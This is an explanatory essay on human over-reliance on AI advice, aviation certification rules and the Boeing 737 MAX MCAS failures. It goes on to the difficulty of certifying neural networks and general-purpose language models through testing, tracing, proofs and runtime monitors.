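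Chiang and Yin (2022) ran a fairer test, in which only some of the lay participants got a tutorial (a "machine learning literacy intervention") before making decisions with a model's help. An interactive tutorial about the specific model reduced over-reliance among people who were already good at the task, but made no difference to those who were bad at it. This makes sense, since a warning that the model can be wrong is of little use to someone who can't tell when it is.

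Case-specific help may do more than a general warning. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half the physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light that summarised the judgements of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

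The trial cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. It was also a fairly easy test of the traffic light, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves and the other three models had no particular reason to make the same ones. When a language model makes a mistake of its own, models with similar training may well agree with it. Three approvals would then be little stronger evidence than one, as with evaluators who copy each other.

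Other changes to the interface have had mixed results. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites evidence that people are less likely to accept a wrong answer when the system expresses doubt, although this depends on the wording. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), participants compared faces and saw the AI's advice only after engaging with the task themselves. This did not significantly improve their overall performance. People who could choose whether to see the advice tended to ask for it when unsure, and were then more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong.

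### When is an explanation worth checking?

Some researchers have concluded from these discouraging results that people are too inclined to trust machines. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue instead, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how often they accepted the AI's wrong answers.

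Finding the way out of a hard maze, for example, takes a while, but checking a route somebody has drawn is quick because one only has to see whether the line crosses a wall. If checking an explanation takes as much work as the original task, people may as well ignore it and either do the task themselves or accept the answer.

A simplified version of this reasoning can be written as a formula. Let *q* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* the share of errors that a check would reveal, *L* the loss from acting on wrong advice, and *k* the cost of the check. If checking never leads someone to reject good advice, it is worthwhile when

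*q* × *d* × *L* > *k*

Suppose a system is wrong one time in ten and a wrong answer takes an hour to put right. Redoing the task to check the answer takes 20 minutes and reveals every error, but it saves only 6 minutes of correction on average, so it isn't worth doing. Checking an explanation takes 2 minutes and reveals half the errors, which saves 3 minutes on average, so it is worth doing. If the explanation revealed only a tenth of the errors, checking it would save 36 seconds on average, and people would be right to skip it.

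The same sum suggests that people will check less as systems improve. If the system is wrong one time in a hundred, even the better explanation saves only 18 seconds. Checking less is fine when a mistake loses an hour's work. In a hospital, a mistake can cost a patient's life, which justifies much more checking. But the clinician who would spend two minutes checking doesn't bear that loss, so a busy clinician may check less than the patient would want.

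Many experiments also used explanations that could hardly have revealed an error. Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people verify the answer, and that most explanations don't. Highlighted words in a book review show which words influenced the system's answer, but the reader still has to read the review and form their own judgment. A list of weights shows how a model calculated an apartment's price, but not what the apartment is worth. For such explanations, *d* in the formula is close to zero, and no amount of skill would make them worth checking.

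This is a good reply to the claim that explanations never help, but it doesn't account for all the failures. Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study could read the cited sources, but when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, they gave up a correct one in 15 of 23 cases. The heat maps in Jabbour and colleagues' study are harder to classify. A map that highlights an irrelevant part of the X-ray is a warning sign, but only to someone who knows that models can pick up on things like a patient's age. A little machine-learning knowledge might help a clinician here, and it shouldn't take 20 hours to teach.

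For most users, though, the evidence suggests that knowing the field, and especially the exact task, helps more than technical skill. It lets them recognise more of the system's errors. A nurse may think to ask whether Mrs Jones had just climbed the stairs when somebody counted her breaths, while a data scientist who could explain how the model weighs her breathing rate might not.

Some errors come with no explanation to check. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid that occasionally failed to point out an event. The students with the aid caught 59% of the events it missed, while those without it caught 97% of them. The hospital alert likewise gives no explanation when it fails to flag a patient, so a nurse can catch the patients it misses only by continuing to look at everyone.

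## What does certification in aviation rest on?

Airline passengers rely on many more people than the phrase "a certified aircraft" suggests.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. The certificate covers only the design, so the manufacturer needs a separate approval to produce aircraft that match it. Licensed mechanics and approved repair shops maintain the aircraft to an approved schedule. Pilots hold licences, train on the type they fly and regularly take tests in a simulator.

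These approvals depend on one another. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for manufacturers, a company has to show that it expects no disastrous failure as long as people build, fly and maintain the aircraft as approved. A well-designed aircraft can still crash if a repair shop supplies a badly calibrated sensor.

Incident reports and accident investigations can reveal problems that regulators missed during approval. Pilots and mechanics report faults and near misses, and NASA runs a confidential scheme that lets them admit mistakes without giving the FAA their names. After an accident, a body separate from the regulator investigates, because the regulator's own approval may be one of the causes. Investigators usually can't ground a fleet, so that decision falls to regulators. Each country's regulator can ban an aircraft type from its airspace without waiting for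 the country that certified it to act.

### Where the one-in-a-billion target comes from

The FAA sets stricter limits on how often a failure may happen when its effects would be worse. It applies these limits to "failure conditions", which are effects on the aircraft, such as a loss of all engine power, regardless of which parts cause them.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
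|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious injuries or deaths | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

British regulators worked out the basis for the last figure in the 1960s, for Concorde. Severe accidents were happening about once in every million flight hours, and the regulators roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that system failures should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every possible failure to check this was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

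10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

The limit therefore applies to each catastrophic failure condition and is based on an assumed round number. The FAA keeps it because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record.

Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, or 75 million hours in total. A failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 7% chance of ever occurring in that fleet. With 100 such conditions, the fleet would have seven or eight accidents, so passengers depend on most conditions being much rarer than the limit allows.

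Nobody could confirm a failure rate of one per billion hours by testing. If a system runs for *T* hours without failing, and its failure rate is constant, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*T* per hour. Lowering that limit to one per billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years.

Engineers instead calculate the failure rate of the whole system from the failure rates of its parts, which they can measure. If each of two sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both sensors, such as ice, the rate rises to about once in 10 million hours, a hundred times the limit. The FAA therefore asks companies to look for shared causes. It also requires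 that no single failure be catastrophic, however low its calculated probability.

Software doesn't fit this calculation well. A program doesn't wear out, and a mistake in it is present in every copy from the start. Two computers running the same program on the same inputs will make the same mistake, so the second is no backup against it. The FAA treats such mistakes as "errors" rather than failures. Nobody can test every possible state of a complex system, so for these systems the FAA relies on a disciplined process for writing and checking the software.

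### How regulators approve software

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, published in 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to meet the rules. The software's level depends on the worst failure it could cause or contribute to, and determines how many objectives the developer must meet.

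| Level | Worst failure | Objectives | Of these, needing an independent check | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Each condition's separate effect on a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement in the program |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | The requirements only |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

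Many objectives concern tracing. Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that developers of Level A software must be able to trace every system requirement forward through more detailed requirements to the code and its tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. For example, if a requirement states that the program must ignore two sensors that disagree by more than five degrees, an assessor should be able to find the lines of code that do this and a test in which the sensors are six degrees apart. Code that matches no requirement counts as a defect even if it works perfectly, because nobody has decided what it should do.

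Coverage testing measures how much of the program the tests have exercised. For example, a program might lower the aircraft's nose only if the nose is too high, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. At Level C, one test with all three conditions true is enough, because it runs the instruction to lower the nose. Level B also requires a test in which the program does not lower the nose. Level A requires evidence that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes four tests: one with all three conditions true, and three with a different one false each time. Testing every combination would take eight tests. For a decision that needs 20 conditions to be true, Level A would take 21 tests, while testing every combination would take more than a million.

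An independent check under DO-178C means that somebody other than the author does it. That person may well work for the same company.

All these methods compare a program with its requirements. If the requirement is to follow the left-hand sensor, a program that meets it will follow that sensor even when it is broken. The methods also assume that somebody can write down what each part of the program should do, which is one reason they are poorly suited to machine-learning models.

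### When does a tool need its own approval?

Developers use other programs to write and check aircraft software, and errors in those tools can lead to errors in the aircraft's software. A tool needs approval (called "qualification") if people rely on its output unchecked, but may not need it if they fully and independently check the output.

The FAA's scheme has five levels of tool qualification. A tool that generates Level A code needs the strictest level because a fault in it can put a new error into the aircraft. A tool that only checks such code needs one of the two lightest, since the worst it can do is miss an existing error.

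In its 2026 paper to Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA applies the same rule to AI tools used by approved aviation organisations, and wants stricter qualification where more depends on the unchecked output. Suppose an airline has an AI tool that reads mechanics' reports and selects those that show signs of a recurring fault. If an engineer still reads every report, the tool may need no qualification. If the engineer reads only the selected reports, the tool needs qualification because nobody checks the ones it left out.

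The check also has to work in practice. Dratsch and colleagues studied radiologists who were free to reject the suggestions they saw, but most still went along with wrong ones. EASA likewise warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

Qualification can also lapse. According to Zietsman, a developer who changes a qualified tool has to work out what the change affects and qualify those parts again. If only the tool's environment changes, the developer has to show that the new environment is equivalent. Keeping an AI tool qualified would be expensive if its supplier updated it every month.

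### Who has to understand what

Aviation still requires a great deal of understanding, but what each person needs to understand depends on their role. Passengers need to know how to fasten a seat belt and where the exits are. Mechanics need to know how to tell a working part from a faulty one. Pilots need to know what each system does, when it acts on its own, how it can fail and how to turn it off, but they don't need to read its source code. Investigators may need everything, including cockpit recordings, factory records and source code, because they can't know in advance what will explain the accident.

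Aircraft designers often rely on pilots' knowledge. If a company's safety analysis assumes that pilots will correct a failure, the FAA wants the company to verify that a warning appears, that pilots will recognise it and that they can respond in time without exceptional skill or strength. The FAA doesn't think anyone can yet calculate the probability that a crew will make a mistake. Once a company has shown that the warning is recognisable and the workload reasonable, its analysis may assume that the crew responds correctly. If the crew doesn't, a failure that the analysis treated as manageable can be catastrophic.

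### What the Boeing 737 MAX's software did

The 737 MAX updated an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines sat in a different position and made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the wing met the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down. According to Fortune (2020), the aim was to make the MAX feel to pilots exactly like the previous 737.

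The fullest account of what went wrong is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its flight-control software, MCAS, used only one at a time. If that sensor read too high, MCAS would push the nose down during normal flight, and could do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

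The rule that no single failure may be catastrophic did not prevent this because Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as only "major". That classification depended on pilots reacting quickly. Federal guidance assumed that they would respond within four seconds, but in a simulator in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten and judged the result "catastrophic". The finding appeared in at least six internal Boeing documents. The rules did not require Boeing to tell the FAA, and the committee found no evidence that it had. In 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power at low speeds and did not repeat the failure analysis.

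The design of MCAS was at fault. The software responded to false readings as its designers had intended, so more thorough testing of the code would probably not have helped. The design even broke Boeing's requirement that MCAS must "not interfere with dive recovery".

### What Boeing did not tell pilots

Hours after its managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA agreed, but the officials responsible did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. Because the manual left MCAS out, most pilots did not know the system existed.

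Boeing had a financial reason to make the MAX seem familiar. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. The FAA approved a computer course that it expected to take about two hours.

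Boeing had also told pilots that an alert would appear when the two angle sensors disagreed. In August 2017 it found that the alert didn't work on most of the fleet, because the software turned it on only in planes with an optional display. The House committee found that Boeing planned to delay the repair until 2020 and didn't tell the airlines or the FAA about the problem until after the first crash. A year after the discovery, the manual Boeing supplied to the Indonesian airline Lion Air still described the alert as if it worked.

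### Who did the approving?

The FAA delegates much of its approval work to the manufacturer's own employees. It has good reason to, since they know the aircraft better than any outsider and the FAA could not easily hire enough engineers to replace them. But the manufacturer also pays their salaries, and in a 2016 internal survey at Boeing, 39% of respondents who did this work said they had perceived "undue pressure".

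Some of them knew about the problems with MCAS. In 2013, one agreed to a plan to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have meant more certification work and training. In 2016, one raised concerns about false sensor readings and repeated activation. Colleagues dismissed these concerns, and nobody reported them to the FAA. The committee acknowledges that not every such failure to inform the FAA broke the rules.

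Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with regulations. The committee took this as evidence against the regulations, since an aircraft model that met them had crashed twice in under five months. According to Good Morning America, Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, denied that the system was broken but conceded that it could be improved.

### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished angle sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and the flight-control software MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew which switches would cut power to the tail surface. They landed safely. The captain logged several warnings but didn't mention the switches.

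The next day's crew therefore lacked the most useful information about their aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA later revoked the certificate of the Florida repair shop that had rebuilt the sensor, because the shop had not kept proper records or shown that it had the equipment and trained staff for its work.

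The crew of the 28 October flight recovered without having heard of MCAS, which gives some support to those who blamed the pilots for the crash. But that crew needed a third person in the cockpit, and the captain of the aircraft that crashed had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours.

Days later, Boeing and the FAA issued warnings to pilots that did not name MCAS. Boeing described it to airlines only after some of them asked. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The standard is that a catastrophic failure should not be expected even once in that time. The FAA still let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

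On 10 March 2019 a false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two MAX crashes to 346. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on 13 March.

### What changed afterwards

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not activate if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep. Pilots can always overpower it with the control column, and they have to train in a simulator. Regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union had reviewed the training together in London, according to Good Morning America. Before the crashes, other countries had largely accepted the FAA's judgement of the MAX, so their approvals added little independent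 evidence that it was safe.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA can still delegate work to manufacturers, but it must now approve the individual employees who do it, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. Manufacturers have to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots. The Act also led the FAA to issue guidance in 2024 that asks for clear documentation of how systems can fail and how long pilots take to respond. Boeing's ten-second test is the kind of evidence such documentation should include.

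## Can an AI system be certified as an aircraft is?

The FAA has agreed on a way to certify one neural network for the cockpit. Collins Aerospace makes software that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, and the company replaced a heavy calculation in it with a small network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (who works for Collins), describes what the company submitted: the network's design, the conditions it is for, the training data and methods, and test results. The pilot can ignore the recommendation, so the software only has to meet Level D, the level for failures with minor effects.

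Regulators have no agreed method for certifying a neural network whose failure could bring down an aircraft. The usual method depends on tracing between requirements and code, and very little of a learned model can be traced this way.

### Why tracing fails

The code of a neural network is short and repetitive. For each layer, it multiplies the inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule such as turning negative results into zero. A developer could trace every line to a requirement, but an assessor still would not know whether the network recommends sensible altitudes, because that depends on the weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the error on a set of examples, and no requirement specifies what any particular weight should be. This is why EASA holds that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning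 process behind it.

Coverage testing fails too. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

Randomness is a smaller problem than people often suppose. Zietsman argues that tracing breaks down because AI systems are non-deterministic, and a language model that picks its words by sampling can indeed answer the same question in two ways. But as Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains, a network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input. If it misreads a certain image today, it will misread that image tomorrow. Its failure rate is the total probability of meeting an input that it gets wrong:

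P(failure) = sum of P(*x*) over every input *x* that the model gets wrong

The rate therefore depends on the model and also on where people use it.

### How far can testing go?

An assessor who can't work out the behaviour from the code can still test it. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent and typical of real use. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, the tester needs that chance to be at most 5%:

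*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

For a failure rate of 1%, this means about 300 cases without a failure. If one case fails, the tester needs about 473 in total. Counting each hour of flight as a trial, the same rule gives these times for the FAA's targets:

| Worst effect of a failure | Target rate per hour | Hours needed without a failure | Time for one aircraft flying day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
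| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 125 days |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

A hundred aircraft could complete the flying listed in the table's second row in about four months, but they would need 34 years for the third row and more than 3,000 years for the fourth.

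*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) is the classic argument that this problem is unavoidable. The two NASA researchers considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run, on average, for 1.14 million years before its first failure.

They then looked at possible shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the falling failure rate. When they tried this with data from an experimental program, the trend implied that 23 bugs would have to be removed and that the last would take about 340,000 years to show up.

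Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than independence would predict. Showing that three very reliable versions do not fail together would take as long as testing the whole system.

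Simulation looks more promising. A thousand simulators, each running a hundred times faster than real time, could complete 3 billion hours in about three and a half years. But this would measure the failure rate only in simulation. Someone would still have to show that the real world adds no other type of failure that occurs even once in a billion hours.

Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept failure-rate targets that tests can verify or give up measuring. Aviation took the second option for ordinary software. Pai notes that its standards deliberately set no failure rate, and they rely instead on the development process, much of which consists of tracing and reviewing code against requirements. A learned model with a one-in-a-billion target is harder to certify than ordinary software, because testing can't establish the rate and relying on the development process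 doesn't work either.

### A modest target in practice

Testing is much more useful when the reliability target is modest. Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when they are about to taxi past a "No Entry" sign. The pilots should see the sign anyway, so a missed warning counts as minor. An earlier safety analysis allowed the network to cause a missed warning on 4 flights in 10,000. An average flight passes two such signs, so Pai halves this to 2 misses per 10,000 signs. By the 3/*p* rule, a tester would need about 15,000 signs without a miss, which would take a lot of taxiing but is feasible.

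The network doesn't have to be nearly that good on each image. It gets twelve images of a sign, and the system gives a warning if the network finds the sign in enough of them. If six are enough and misses are independent, the system will miss fewer than 2 signs in 10,000 with a network that misses the sign in 12% of images.

But the twelve images are unlikely to be independent. In Pai's example, the aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, the camera has to find the sign from 85 metres away, and the pilot takes three seconds to react. After allowing for braking, only about 1.2 seconds remain for all twelve images. If low sun spoils one image, it will probably spoil the rest. If this happened at one sign in a thousand, the system would miss five times as many signs as the target allows, however well the network did at the others. So the tester has to count signs rather than images. Otherwise, 15,000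 images of 1,250 signs could be mistaken for 15,000 independent trials.

### Declaring the conditions and checking the learning

Regulators have been looking for a replacement for tracing, and one candidate is the system's operational design domain. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about EASA's latest guidance, reports that EASA calls this a "proxy" for tracing. A company that can't trace an output to a requirement can instead show that the output arose under conditions it had declared and tested.

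The value of certifying an AI system depends on the list of conditions the certification covers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) found two different lists for the same type of collision-avoidance system. One gives only ranges for the network's numerical inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, while the other includes the weather, the time of day and the pilot's reaction time. A longer list is more informative but harder to test. Ten conditions with five settings each make nearly 10 million combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take about 3 billion tests. Developers therefore have to choose which combinations matter enough to test, and they can't include conditions that nobody listed.

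The second candidate is learning assurance. It means planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs as required on inputs it has not seen. Engineers usually draw the development of aircraft systems as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for the learning, which makes a W. In outline, the developer:

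- sets requirements for the learned part, including its operational design domain;
- collects and labels data, and checks that they are correct and represent those conditions;
- trains the model, then tests it on data kept separate from the training data;
- converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer, and shows that the conversion has not changed its behaviour;
- tests the complete system against its original requirements.

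The fourth step is easy to overlook. Developers train networks on powerful computers, often using software that an aircraft can't run, and small differences between the two systems can change the output in borderline cases.

EASA also wants a numerical limit on how much worse the model could do on new inputs than on its training data. Theory provides such limits, but they can be useless for large networks. One textbook formula gives the limit as

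√((ln *N* + 3) / 2*n*)

where *n* is the number of training examples and *N* the number of different networks that training could have produced. A network with a million 32-bit weights has up to 2^32,000,000 possible versions. With a million examples, the formula guarantees that the error rate on new inputs is at most 333 percentage points higher than on the training data. There are sharper formulas, but according to Christensen and colleagues EASA acknowledges that the limits are typically too loose for large networks. Testing on fresh data gives much better limits, and then the 3/*p* rule applies again.

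The FAA has a different worry, that learning assurance emphasises the development process over the finished product. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA wants evidence about the deployed model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and whether the data cover all valid inputs. The FAA has a good point about low-risk systems, since testers can measure the product directly. They can't do this for high-risk systems, so most of the confidence would have to come from the process. Decades of safe flights suggest that the process for ordinary aircraft software works, but learning assurance has no such record yet.

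### Proofs and backups for collision avoidance

Mathematical proof can cover more inputs than any test. Much of the research on such proofs concerns ACAS X, a new family of systems that tell pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Its designers worked out the advice in advance and stored it in tables that score each possible instruction in each situation. According to Christensen and colleagues, even a cut-down version needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while recent flight computers have about half a gigabyte. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the tables in less space.

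A program called Reluplex proved ten properties of some early networks of this kind. A typical property is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and dead ahead. To prove this, Reluplex has to show that no input describing such a situation produces that output. Each neuron is either on or off, so a network with 300 neurons has up to 2^300 combinations. Reluplex can skip most of them, but the computation still grows exponentially with network size. A later comparison of verification tools found none that could both settle every question and handle large networks.

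Christensen and colleagues used a simpler method called a safety net. They trained small networks on simplified public versions of the tables, then compared the networks' output with every table entry. The networks for horizontal manoeuvres agreed with 99.65% of the entries and those for vertical manoeuvres with 97.77%. They stored every disagreement in a separate list, which the system checks before it consults a network, so the combined system always agrees with the original table. It takes up about 5 megabytes for horizontal manoeuvres and 223 for vertical ones, so both would fit in current flight computers. The list of roughly 800,000 exceptions accounts for nearly all of the 223 megabytes.

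The guarantee holds only for the points in the table, and the system treats any situation between two points as if it were the nearest one. The horizontal version also assumes that both aircraft fly at about 120 knots, while the full standard goes up to 600. A system that agrees with the table will still give bad advice wherever the table's advice is bad.

Most tasks people want neural networks for have no table of right answers. Even for small colour photographs, 224 pixels square, the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits. Nobody can list the right answer for each image, and there would be little need for the network if somebody could.

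A backup monitor can work without having the right answer in advance. It might check whether the input is within the declared conditions or whether the output is physically possible, and hand over to the pilot or a simpler program if the check fails. Developers can write the monitor as ordinary software and certify it in the usual way.

Adding a monitor doesn't by itself reduce the testing needed, however. Suppose a network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one such error in 1,000. Together they would fail once in 10 million hours, the target for hazardous failures. To confirm the monitor's miss rate, a tester needs to see it catch about 3,000 of the network's errors without missing any. At one error per 10,000 hours, collecting them takes 30 million hours, as long as testing the whole system directly. The tester could create errors artificially to save time,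 but the network's real errors may be harder to catch.

### What can an assessor learn from inside a model?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026) tried to give assessors a different kind of evidence. Their network finds the corners of a runway in a photograph so that a computer can calculate the aircraft's position. An error of more than two pixels can throw that estimate off by hundreds of metres. Good results on test images may not be enough, because the network could be relying on something that often appears with runways in those images, such as a certain kind of haze.

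The researchers broke down the network's internal activity into 512 recurring patterns, using images from four sources: two simulators and two collections of satellite pictures. They classed a pattern as content, such as a runway edge, if it appeared in much the same way whatever the source, and as style, such as colour or lighting, if it varied with the source. The last stage of the network, which places the corners, put almost all its weight on content.

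This is useful evidence that no accuracy score could provide. But the test for content is weak in one respect, because none of the four sources is a camera on a real aircraft. If all four share a quirk that real photographs lack, the method would class the quirk as content. Valentin and colleagues present their test as a minimum that a model should pass. They don't think anyone can yet fully explain how such a network reaches each decision.

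They also built a monitor that uses 34 of the patterns to judge whether the network has found enough of the runway to be relied on. Given one suitable and one unsuitable image, the monitor ranks the suitable one higher about 96% of the time. That figure comes from an artificial set of images, and it doesn't measure how many unsuitable images the monitor would accept in service, which depends on the threshold the developer sets.

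### Where the rules stand

European rules for AI in aviation are still proposals. In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, detailed specifications that would bring the requirements of the EU's AI Act into aviation. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and connect the general specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, EASA said that it would at first limit how critical an AI system may be, and that safety-related systems would not be allowed to keep learning in service.

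EASA's concept paper is non-binding guidance. EASA updated it in draft in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The new version covers more kinds of AI, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft would also let a company meet a standard one level lower if its system makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. That could be reasonable for a system that prevents more accidents than it causes, but someone would have to measure the benefit before the system had flown much.

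Industry is writing its own technical standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It could do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. When the committee released a draft for comment in August 2025, the two bodies behind the standard, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), were aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, now with a target of 31 December 2026, and lists supporting reports as expected in mid-2027.

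The first edition will cover only Levels C and D, where the worst failures are major or minor. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, could not agree on guidance for Levels A and B. A hundred aircraft can gather the evidence for a major failure in months but need decades for a hazardous one, so the edition's limit falls about where testing stops being practical.

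### When the conditions change

A certificate describes a system under the conditions in which it was tested. Those conditions can later change, even if nobody modifies the system and it stays within its operational design domain.

Suppose the sign detector misses 1 sign in 10,000 in dry daylight and 20 in 10,000 on rainy nights. If 5% of the test signs were from rainy nights, the average is 1.95 misses in 10,000, just under the target of 2. The airline then moves its aircraft to routes where 40% of taxiing happens on rainy nights. The average rises to 8.6, more than four times the target, although the network has not changed and the declared conditions always included rain and darkness. Pai therefore wants a description of the domain to include how often each kind of input occurs.

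EASA's proposal would require companies to monitor performance in service, which could work well for the sign detector. An airline with 500 flights a day would pass 10,000 signs in ten days. If pilots reported every miss, the airline would see eight or nine misses instead of the expected two. But for a failure that should happen once in a billion hours, a fourfold increase would probably go unnoticed for years, and the first evidence of it could be a crash. Monitoring the inputs helps because an airline can count rainy nights before any failure occurs.

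### When the model changes

If the airline's supplier retrains the network on more pictures of rainy nights, the result is a new model. With ordinary software, tracing helps engineers work out which parts a change affects and which tests to repeat. Retraining can alter every weight, so it may improve the network's performance in rain but worsen it in daylight. The safe assumption is that none of the old test results still apply.

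Seeking approval for every update is slow and discourages suppliers from fixing known problems. The US Food and Drug Administration addresses this for medical devices with the predetermined change control plan. As Zietsman describes it, the manufacturer specifies in advance what kinds of changes it may make and what level of performance would require it to go back to the regulator. The maker of a hospital alert might plan to retrain it every year on data from recent patients, keeping the same inputs and wards, and to release the new version only if it still flags at least 80% of patients who deteriorate.

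The plan's reliability depends on how the maker tests the new version. If the maker uses 10,000 patients, of whom 200 deteriorate, its estimate of that 80% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 5.5 percentage points. To reduce the margin to 2 points, it would need about 1,500 deteriorating patients, or 77,000 patients in all. The test patients also have to be new. If the maker tries twenty versions on the same records and releases the one with the best score, part of that score will be luck.

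Within these limits, change control plans are a good solution for systems with measurable targets. They don't help with changes nobody foresaw, such as using the alert on children. They also couldn't work for a one-in-a-billion target, because the maker has no quick test to repeat after each update.

### General-purpose models

The systems discussed so far each have one job. A general-purpose language model can summarise a maintenance log, draft a letter to a patient or write software, and its users keep finding new uses for it. The 3/*p* rule assumes that the test cases are typical of real use, but no such set of cases exists for a model that people can ask anything. Testing a thousand tasks with 300 cases each would support a claim about those tasks, but any new task would still be untested.

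EASA's new draft covers only AI built for specific jobs. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft places artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that could do almost any intellectual task, outside "the boundaries of what can presently be certified". It does allow for existing language models, but strictly limits how critical their use may be. The sensible approach is to certify a particular use of a model instead of the model itself. An airline could test a fixed version of a language model on a few thousand old mechanics' reports, then use it only to sort such reports into twelve categories. Certifying that use would provide very little assurance about the same model in a chatbot.

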